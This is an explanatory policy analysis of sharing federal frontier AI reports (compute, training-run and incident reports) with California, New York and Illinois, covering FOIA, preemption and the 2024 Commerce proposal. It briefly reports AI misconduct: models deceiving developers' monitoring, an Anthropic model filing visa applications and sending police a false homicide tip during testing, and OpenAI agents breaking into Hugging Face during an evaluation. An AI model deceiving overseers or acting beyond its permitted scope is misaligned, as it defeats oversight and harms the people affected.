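# Sharing federally collected frontier AI reports with state governments

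## The reports, the agencies and the rules on secrecy

Frontier AI reports are documents in which the companies that build the most capable AI models tell a government about their computing hardware, the models they are training and the accidents they have had. Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have passed measures that make these companies report safety incidents to a state office. Congress has passed nothing comparable, but several proposals would send such reports to a federal agency. The leading ones would also stop the states from running their own reporting systems. If one of these proposals becomes law, somebody will have to decide whether state officials may read the reports the federal agency receives.

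The laws and bills call these companies frontier developers, and usually define them as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many.

### Three kinds of report

A compute report describes the computing hardware that a company owns or plans to acquire, such as the size and location of a cluster. It would reveal the company's investment plans to rivals. A government also has reason to keep it secret, because a list of the country's largest clusters would help a saboteur or a foreign intelligence service, and anyone who knows a cluster's size can use the arithmetic above to estimate how large a model its owner could train by a given date. Big data centers are hard to hide, so the chip counts and plans are probably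 more sensitive than the buildings.

A training-run report covers one model. It gives the computation used in training, the results of safety tests, and the measures that protect the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a description of these security measures would be useful to a thief. Test results can be even more dangerous to disclose. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after the model reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems. If a test report listed those vulnerabilities, attackers could use it to exploit any that had not yet been fixed.

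An incident report records that something has gone wrong. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists four kinds of critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill: unauthorized access to a model's weights or theft of them, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company may want a report kept secret because it fears lawsuits and embarrassment, or because it has not yet fixed the flaw that let the incident happen. Investigators may want secrecy so that a thief does not learn what they know.

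Outsiders, including state governments, often need incident reports more quickly than the other two kinds. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a homicide. A report sent only to the federal government would have reached the police late, or not at all if nobody passed it on.

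### Who collects what in December 2026

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 allow 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group. California also collects confidential summaries of the risks that developers find in their internal use of their models. New York and Illinois require current filings on a large developer's ownership and business, and none of the three states requires a compute report.

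The federal government has asked for compute and training-run reports before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 did so under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the first demands for test results. The Commerce Department proposed a standing rule later in 2024 but never finished it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires reports on compute or training runs, or incident reports like those the states collect.

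The federal government gets most of its information about frontier AI through agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests unreleased models under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026, Federal Register), set up what CSIS describes as a voluntary framework for early government access to models. At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that this accord is also voluntary.

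On October 9, after Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, declared that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and that doing so "is not optional." A week later, the task force had started work with a 120-day clock, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The declaration is the closest thing so far to a federal duty to report incidents, but the statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, cites no statute and names no penalty. A company that ignored it would risk displeasing officials, but it is hard to say what law it would have broken. The statement tells companies to cooperate with state as well as federal law enforcement, but it does not give states any right to see the reports.

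Two other developments of the autumn involve related disclosures, but neither requires developers to report their compute or training runs. A Commerce Department rule on advanced chips took effect on November 19. It requires a license for shipments to five more countries, exempts some American-owned buyers there, and makes exporters report the exempt transactions, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Those reports cover chips sent abroad, not what a developer has built in the United States. In late October, an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed that developers disclose to the federal government how they use AI to build new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The proposal has no legal force.

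The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal duty to report incidents. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Three ways to arrange the filing

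Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring, badly enough to count as a critical safety incident. There are three basic ways to arrange what happens next.

By default, the state laws require separate filings, so the company writes to New York and Illinois by Thursday and to California within 15 days, or sooner if lives are at risk. Each state office gets its own report and can ask its own questions. This takes lawyers' time, and the company risks telling the three offices slightly different things while the facts are still coming in.

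In the second arrangement, states accept a federal filing without seeing it. The company reports once, to an agency such as CAISI, and an equivalence clause in state law treats that report as compliance with the state's own rule. This arrangement costs the company the least and creates the fewest copies of the report. But state officials know at most that a report exists, and they have little chance of finding out if it was late or left out the worst part.

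Alternatively, a company could report once to the federal government, and states could read that report. A statute might send copies to every state or only to officials who ask for them (an opt-in). State officials with a copy would then have the same information as federal officials. But each extra copy gives hackers another opportunity to steal the report, and each office that holds one has its own disclosure rules.

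The second and third arrangements are both forms of a single filing, and under both a state can rely on a federal report only if federal law requires one. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026 that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would not have required one in the example. As the Future of Privacy Forum reads it, the draft's list of critical safety incidents left out models that use deception to evade their developer's controls, which the state laws include. The company would therefore not have had to report to the federal government on the Monday, and the states would have had no federal report to accept or read. The July bill added deception to the list. The draft also exempted developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only to their category of large developers. It had no counterpart to the ownership filings that New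 York and Illinois call for. In some places, however, the draft was broader than the state laws because it did not require actual harm where they do.

Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. For incident reports, that patchwork currently consists of three very similar measures, and incidents serious enough to report should be rare, so a single filing would probably remove only a modest amount of duplicate work. It would remove more if other states adopted similar measures, and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Compute reports involve no duplication, so letting states read the federal ones would give them information they have never had, which may be a reason either to share the reports or to be cautious about sharing them.

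### FOIA and the state public-records laws

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets almost anyone ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to decide. It must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if an exemption covers only some passages it must black those out and release the rest. A requester who meets a refusal can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court, where the agency has to justify itself. Three of the exemptions matter for AI reports:

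- Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national defense or foreign policy.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute specifically shields from disclosure.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a company or other person.

A FOIA exemption usually lets an agency withhold a record but does not itself forbid release. Prohibitions come from other laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for a federal employee to reveal a company's business secrets without legal authority. A statute that sets up a reporting program can also contain its own secrecy clause, and Exemption 3 then exempts the records that clause covers from disclosure under FOIA.

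Every state has its own public-records law for state and local agencies. An agency that receives a request generally has a deadline and must either release the record or cite an exemption, but the details vary. California gives an agency ten days to decide and lets it withhold a record when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Illinois allows five working days. New York protects business information if its release would cause substantial injury to a company's competitive position, which the agency or the company may have to prove in court. Virginia gives the right to request records only to its own citizens and certain news media. A legislature can also exempt a specific kind of report, but an exemption for reports that companies file under the state's own statute might not cover a copy the state received from the federal government.

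FOIA applies only to federal agencies. Once a state office holds a copy of a report, a journalist or a competitor can request it under that state's records law, and the state official cannot refuse by citing FOIA's Exemption 4. The Trade Secrets Act does not prevent release either, because it covers federal personnel. A confidentiality agreement between the federal and state offices is weak protection, since courts have generally not let agencies avoid a records law by agreement. If many states hold copies, a requester can try the state with the fewest exemptions. A federal statute would change this if its secrecy clause covered the report no matter who held it. The records laws of California, New York and Illinois would allow officials to withhold the report under such a clause, because they exempt material that federal law keeps confidential. Where a state law has no such exemption, Congress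 can override it. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that restricts how state motor-vehicle offices release drivers' personal information.

### Preemption

That override is an instance of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Preemption rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by stating in a statute which ones it displaces. Courts can also find implied preemption when a state law conflicts with a federal one or regulates a field that Congress has reserved entirely for federal law.

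In AI policy, "preemption" usually refers to proposals to displace state regulation of AI itself, not just state records laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill. A president cannot cancel state statutes by order, so President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for legislation. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The FRONTIER Act would preempt by subject, barring states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists the three state measures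 as examples of laws the clause targets. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

A state that runs its own filing system has a right to read the reports and doesn't need the federal copy. If Congress ends that system, the federal copy becomes the only one, and the state has only the access that the federal statute grants. State police and emergency managers would still deal with the consequences of an incident on their territory, and legislators would still write the laws on the use of AI that these bills leave alone. The June draft also let state attorneys general seek injunctions against developers that broke its rules, but an attorney general with no right to read the reports would have to learn of a late or false one from a whistleblower or the press. The drafters seem to have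 recognized this problem. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the June draft says that large developers report incidents to "federal and state regulators", and the July bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports.

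## The 2024 Commerce Department proposal for compute and training-run reports

The federal government came closest to a standing system of compute and training-run reports on September 11, 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, proposed a rule in the Federal Register. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have carried out Executive Order 14110. BIS never finished the rule, but the statutes that would have governed its reports are still in force, and they would largely determine what a state could see if Commerce revived the proposal.

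### What companies would have filed

The proposal would have required a report for a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or for acquiring, building or coming into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second whose machines were linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach that speed if each chip had a peak of 1,000 trillion operations a second. The proposal would have counted a chip's ordinary peak, not the higher figure that manufacturers quote for calculations that skip zeros.

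Chips in use run well below their peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, those 100,000 chips would match the earlier example of a cluster that performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the cluster threshold roughly covered the machines that could train a reportable model within a month. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of 10^23 operations.

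The proposal would have required a company to email BIS a notice by the 15th of January, April, July or October, listing the reportable activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions. The company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything BIS didn't understand. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

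BIS's questions had to cover four subjects:

- the company's current and planned training of dual-use foundation models (the order's term for large general-purpose models with potentially dangerous abilities), and how it protected that training from attack;
- who owned and held the models' weights, and what physical and digital security protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about them;
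- anything else that bore on the models' safety and reliability or on national security.

BIS wanted the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, copy itself, or make it easier to produce biological weapons.

The short notices were much less sensitive than companies' answers to BIS's questions. A notice that a company plans a large training run by October would interest its competitors, but the answers would also interest thieves and terrorists. A sharing program could send states only the notices. BIS doesn't seem to have considered this. The proposed rule didn't provide for state access, and BIS certified that the rule had no "federalism implications", the standard phrase for a rule with little effect on state governments.

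BIS estimated that the survey would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies then exceeded the thresholds. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly a sixth of one employee's working year. The estimate looks low for questions about security and red-teaming, but even five times as much work would be a trivial expense for a company training models on this scale. Saving companies from duplicate paperwork is therefore a weak reason for a single filing here, and limiting the number of copies is a better one.

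### What became of the rule

BIS had already used the same authority once, on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule would have made the survey quarterly.

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The comment period closed on October 11. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), submitted for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-teaming and safety practices, a registry of chips, and a confidential channel for AI companies' workers to inform the government. It proposed confidentiality for those workers, not for the companies' data, and did not ask for state access.

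President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect the reports. FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rulemaking, still lists the document as a proposal. The answers to the January 2024 survey should still be confidential, because their protection comes from the statute under which the government obtained them, not from the order.

The revocation also did not change the Defense Production Act. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes the act as a broad set of authorities to influence domestic industry in the interest of national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand information from any person for studies of the industrial base while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. The administration was still using the act in October 2026 to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the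 Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). In November, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would help survey about 500 manufacturing entities on 3D printing for defense.

Commerce could probably survey AI developers again without a new statute, but it would need a defense purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its 2024 proposal by the military's need for reliable and secure models, and it also cited the risk of misuse by foreign adversaries when it announced the proposal. Informing state regulators would be an awkward reason to invoke a defense statute.

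### Whether Commerce could have given the reports to a state

The main obstacle was the secrecy clause in section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. The clause covers information that the president deems confidential or for which the company requests confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose this information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

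Commerce's regulations would have made every answer to the proposed survey confidential from the start. Even if the department had relaxed those regulations to give states access, any company could have restored confidentiality for its answers by requesting it.

The clause does not define "disclosure", and it is less obvious that giving a report privately to a state office counts. The section's history supports arguments on both sides. From 1953 to 1992, the section contained another paragraph, on information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency. That paragraph prohibited disclosure "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. A supporter of sharing could argue that Congress named government recipients when it meant a prohibition to cover them, so the surviving clause must concern only release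 to the public.

But the old paragraph also treated a transfer between two government offices as a kind of disclosure, and it shows that Congress could write exceptions for specific recipients, though it wrote none for states. This seems the stronger argument, especially since a state is a separate government with its own public-records law. A Commerce employee would be unwise to rely on the other argument, given the risk of a year in prison.

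The president could still use the national-defense exception. The act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, so if thieves stole a model's weights from a data center in Texas, a president could plausibly find that keeping the report from the Texas police would harm the national defense. A standing order to send every quarterly report to all fifty states would be harder to justify, although the clause does not require a separate finding for each report and courts tend to defer to presidents on defense.

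Removing the companies' names and giving each state only totals would not have helped much either. With at most 15 companies reporting, the total computing power in a given state might well belong to one of them. A state could, however, have required the developer to file the same answers separately and directly with it, because the clause does not stop a company from disclosing its own information.

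The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, protects business information no matter how the government obtained it. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or certain financial data "to any extent not authorized by law" can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year and removed from their job. The words "to any extent" would cover disclosure to a single state official.

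Another law can authorize the disclosure, as the Department of Justice stressed in older guidance on the act. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), where the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports on its employment of women and minorities, the Supreme Court explained that a regulation can provide this authorization if it has the force of law. Congress must have given the agency power to issue the regulation, and the agency must have followed the required procedure. A policy memo or an informal agreement with a state would not be enough on its own.

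The 2024 rule contained no authorization of this kind, and BIS could not have added one, because a regulation cannot permit what section 705(d) forbids. Under *Chrysler*, companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal statute, but they can ask a court to set aside an agency's unlawful decision to disclose. A developer that learned in time of a plan to send its answers to California could therefore have sued before the disclosure.

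FOIA would not have prevented Commerce from sharing the reports with states, since its exemptions only permit an agency to refuse a request. Exemption 4 would have let Commerce withhold the reports from everyone else. For decades, courts generally applied the exemption to compulsory business filings only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in from food stamps, and the lower courts had ordered the release because the likely harm to grocers was too small. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government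 receives it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is required.

The 2024 reports would probably have met both conditions. AI labs usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Commerce also promised confidentiality in the proposal. A company that publishes a figure gives up protection for that figure, but not for the more detailed figures behind it.

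Some red-team results might have been harder to protect from disclosure. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial just because its release would have commercial consequences. The size of a computing cluster is plainly commercial information. The result of a test in which a model deceives its overseers is perhaps less clearly commercial, though a court might treat it as information about the company's product.

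Since 2016, FOIA has also required an agency that withholds a record to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits the release. This requirement brings back part of the inquiry that *Argus Leader* removed. For reports under the Defense Production Act, section 705(d) should satisfy the requirement and might also support withholding under Exemption 3.

*Argus Leader* also made sharing with states a little harder. As Department of Justice guidance notes, FOIA authorizes the release of any record that no exemption covers, so the Trade Secrets Act does not prevent it. FOIA does not authorize the release of records covered by Exemption 4. By widening that exemption, the Court increased the number of business records that federal employees cannot give to a state unless another law permits it.

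### When sharing forfeits an exemption

If Congress had solved these problems by authorizing Commerce to share reports, and Commerce had sent one to a California office in confidence, a journalist might then have asked Commerce for its copy. The journalist might have argued that Commerce had waived Exemption 4, meaning it had lost the right to claim the exemption, by showing the report to an outsider.

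Courts have usually rejected the argument when the agency controlled the sharing. The Department of Justice's *Waiver & Discretionary Disclosure*, a chapter of its guide to FOIA, collects the leading cases. In *Interco v. FTC* (1979), a court treated disclosure to state attorneys general as a limited, nonpublic release for legislative or law-enforcement purposes. In *Erb v. Department of Justice* (1983), the FBI kept its exemption after giving an investigative report to a local prosecutor. *General Electric v. EPA* (1998) reached the same result for documents that federal agencies share when they consult states on federal policy. These cases fit a state-access program fairly well, but all three are trial-court decisions, which other courts need not follow, and *Erb* concerned an exemption for law-enforcement records.

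The most worrying precedent for such a program is *Watkins v. Customs and Border Protection* (2011). A statute required the customs agency to tell trademark owners about seized counterfeit goods, and the agency did not restrict how the owners used the information. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the agency had forfeited Exemption 4 through this "no-strings-attached disclosure," even though the statute required it. If Congress told Commerce to send AI reports to states but did not restrict their further use, Commerce could lose the exemption for every report it sent.

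The appeals court in Washington was more lenient in *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), holding that the government could still withhold photographs it had released to delegates at the UN Security Council because the information had not become truly public. But FOIA lets people sue where they live as well as in Washington, so a requester in San Francisco could choose the Ninth Circuit and rely on *Watkins*. Congress could easily avoid the problem by making written restrictions a condition of access.

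An agency can also lose an exemption by breaking its own rules. The Navy once gave a report on an aircraft accident to the manufacturer, which was in a separate lawsuit with the person requesting the report. According to the Department of Justice's *The Effect of Prior Disclosure* (1983), an appeals court at first found no waiver because the release served a governmental purpose. When the case came back in 1979, the court found that the Navy had not followed its own regulations on circulating such reports and had waived the exemption for the portions it had released. Courts generally do not find a waiver when an employee acting alone leaks a report. But a Commerce office that knowingly sent reports to a state in breach of its confidentiality regulation could both expose its staff to prosecution and weaken the exemption.

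The state might later release its copy under its own public-records law, and the report would then no longer be secret, even if Commerce could still withhold its own copy. Courts have held that releases by local police and a city government did not waive federal exemptions, so Commerce could perhaps keep refusing requests. But in 2002 a court in California ordered a federal agency to release two records after finding that identical ones were available from a local government office.

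### Models below the trigger

If Commerce revived the rule today, it would also need a different threshold for training runs. In 2024, BIS noted that its minimum threshold exceeded the compute used to train all or virtually all models in use, and it expected more companies to cross it as the technology advanced. But on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had stayed below the threshold, using fewer than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also responded to OpenAI's release of its pretraining loss trend by publishing Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training.

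*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post citing a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, reports that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training. Anthropic therefore did not stay below 10^26 by leaving that stage out of the count. A reply to the post points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have exceeded 10^26. A reporting requirement triggered at that level might still cover those models, but it would miss the rest.

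According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, but it deserves some credit on this point for requesting a rule it expects to affect mainly itself.

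The proposed 2024 rule might have reached some smaller models indirectly. A company that reported a large cluster would have received BIS's questions even if none of its training runs exceeded 10^26. Those questions covered dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by size and abilities, with no minimum amount of computation. But BIS wrote that it intended the requirements for models that met its technical conditions, so a company could have argued that smaller ones were exempt. A developer that rented computing from a cloud provider might also have argued that only the provider possessed the cluster.

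Lowering only the training threshold would leave another gap. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, could perform 10^25 operations in 29 days but have only about a tenth of the computing power needed to trigger a compute report. If Congress or Commerce wants to know in advance where such models could be trained, it has to lower the cluster threshold too. That would require more companies to report and increase the number of sensitive reports to protect.

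McCandlish also argued that regulators should look at what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run. Test results would probably track danger better than computation. Pretraining loss is another possible measure, but Kaplan notes that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn skills such as writing code.

Any trigger based on performance also makes advance notice difficult. BIS could ask for notice six months ahead because companies plan their computation in advance, but nobody knows that early exactly how a model will score. A lower compute threshold is probably the better trigger for the short notices, and BIS could then use test results to decide which models get the long list of questions.

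## How California, New York and Illinois treat a federal filing

California, New York and Illinois would each let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own, if a state office had first approved the federal rule. Only New York would then require the developer to send the state a copy of its federal report. In California and Illinois, a developer could report a serious incident to the federal government fully and on time without any state official seeing the report.

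### What each state collects

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced much of the original with California's wording, according to a comparison by the law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They also moved the reports from the state's homeland security division to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes a portal that DIGIT opened on November 10, where large developers must register. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

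Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays the audits until 2028.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
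|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
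| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 24-hour warning can go to a different office from the one that collects the other reports. SB 53, as published by the legal research site CounselStack, requires the developer to warn whichever authority is appropriate to the incident, such as the police. New York and Illinois have the same rule. A developer could therefore have to call a police department within a day and send a written report to California's state government two weeks later.

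The states' written incident reports can be short. Each state's form must ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. The questions the Commerce Department planned in 2024 would have gathered far more information, so a copy of a federal report might be more sensitive than the incident reports the states collect themselves.

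The states will probably receive few reports. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Illinois uses the same definitions. The theft and sale of weights would therefore not trigger a report until somebody was hurt. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm, but it must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

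Narayan (2026) describes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation of their hacking skills. Even without the compute threshold that Anthropic's McCandlish criticized, the break-in would be hard to fit into these definitions unless it injured someone or the agents deceived OpenAI's monitoring.

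Few companies have to report. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two companies, OpenAI and xAI, that had publicly crossed the compute threshold, and only OpenAI also had the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large." The number may well have grown since. New York and Illinois must both publish lists of the large developers that file ownership statements, so the count should be clearer in 2027.

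### Replacing the state's rule with a federal one

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 72 hours and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, left the state laws in place. Developers would still have to file separately with the states until a state office designated the federal statute as an acceptable substitute.

California's Office of Emergency Services and New York's DIGIT may, by regulation, accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's incident report if the rule meets two conditions. Its requirements for incident reports must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule does not have to require any report to the state.

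Illinois law requires the state's emergency management agency to designate federal rules that qualify, so the agency has less choice. But fewer rules will qualify, because a federal rule must also require large developers to undergo independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's own. Even a demanding statute would not qualify if it dealt only with incident reports.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) observes that none of the laws defines "substantially equivalent", which leaves the state offices considerable discretion. Some cases would still be easy. A federal deadline of 15 days would match California's but would be five times as long as New York and Illinois allow. The June draft of the Great American AI Act left out deceptive models, which would have given any of the three offices good grounds to refuse to accept it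 as equivalent. If a federal agency later weakened a rule that California or New York had designated, the state would have to revoke the designation, and the state's own reporting duty would apply again.

The states can generally rely only on reports that federal law requires, but they can also designate federal guidance, which usually has no legal force of its own. If CAISI published a voluntary standard for incident reports and California designated it, a developer that chose to follow the standard would be bound by it under state law. The Super Intelligence Force's October declaration might be a candidate, though a state office would have trouble showing that it matches a detailed statute.

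After a state designates a rule, each developer decides whether to use it and declares its decision to the state office. It can go back to the state's rule later. What the federal rule replaces depends on the state:

- In New York, it replaces the 72-hour report and the 24-hour warning. The quarterly summaries and the ownership statement continue.
- In California, it replaces the duties in the section on incident reports. The quarterly summaries continue, because the duty to file them is in another section.
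- In Illinois, it can replace anything in the act "to the extent that" the developer meets the federal standard. Morrison Foerster reads this as including the audits and the published safety framework.

A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. New York's attorney general could seek up to $1 million from a large developer that missed CAISI's deadline, even if federal officials had decided not to pursue the violation. But New York's and Illinois's penalty clauses for missed incident reports apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must also report but faces no civil penalty under those clauses if it doesn't.

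None of the three states appears to have designated a federal rule yet. Morrison Foerster described designation as a future step in September, and there is still no federal statute on incident reports to designate. For now the clauses matter mainly as a defense against preemption claims. If Congress passed a reporting law that did not mention the states, a developer might argue that the state laws conflicted with it and were impliedly preempted. A state could reply that the developer could comply with both by following the federal rule. That reply would be weaker if a court found that Congress had taken over the whole field, and it would fail against a statute that expressly preempted the state laws.

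### Who would see the federal report

Unlike California and Illinois, New York requires developers that use the federal route to send DIGIT copies of their federal incident reports "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities." The requirement is in S8828, the bill that amended the RAISE Act. Cooley describes New York's mechanism as mirroring California's, which is true except that SB 53 has no such requirement.

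Suppose a developer has chosen the federal route in all three states and discovers on a Monday that its model has been deceiving the company's monitoring. By Thursday it must file with CAISI and send DIGIT a copy. Officials in California and Illinois receive nothing. If the company waits until the following Monday, it has violated the law of all three states, but only New York has a document that shows the date.

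New York could learn of incidents that its own law does not cover. A developer following the federal standard has to send the state copies of any critical safety incident report that the standard requires. If the federal rule covered every theft of model weights, DIGIT would learn of thefts that had injured nobody, which a developer following New York's own rule would not have to report.

State officials depend mostly on insiders to learn of incidents that a company never reported to anyone, because copies of federal filings cannot reveal them. LawAI notes that SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities that their company failed to report an incident, and Illinois protects employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. New York removed similar provisions when it amended the RAISE Act, although its general whistleblower statute still applies. California's attorney general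 could also subpoena a developer's federal filings, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

California might also end up with misleading statistics. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official schedule of agency reports. If the largest developers switched to reporting under a federal rule, their incidents would drop out of the summaries unless the federal agency shared the reports with the state, and legislators might think AI had become safer.

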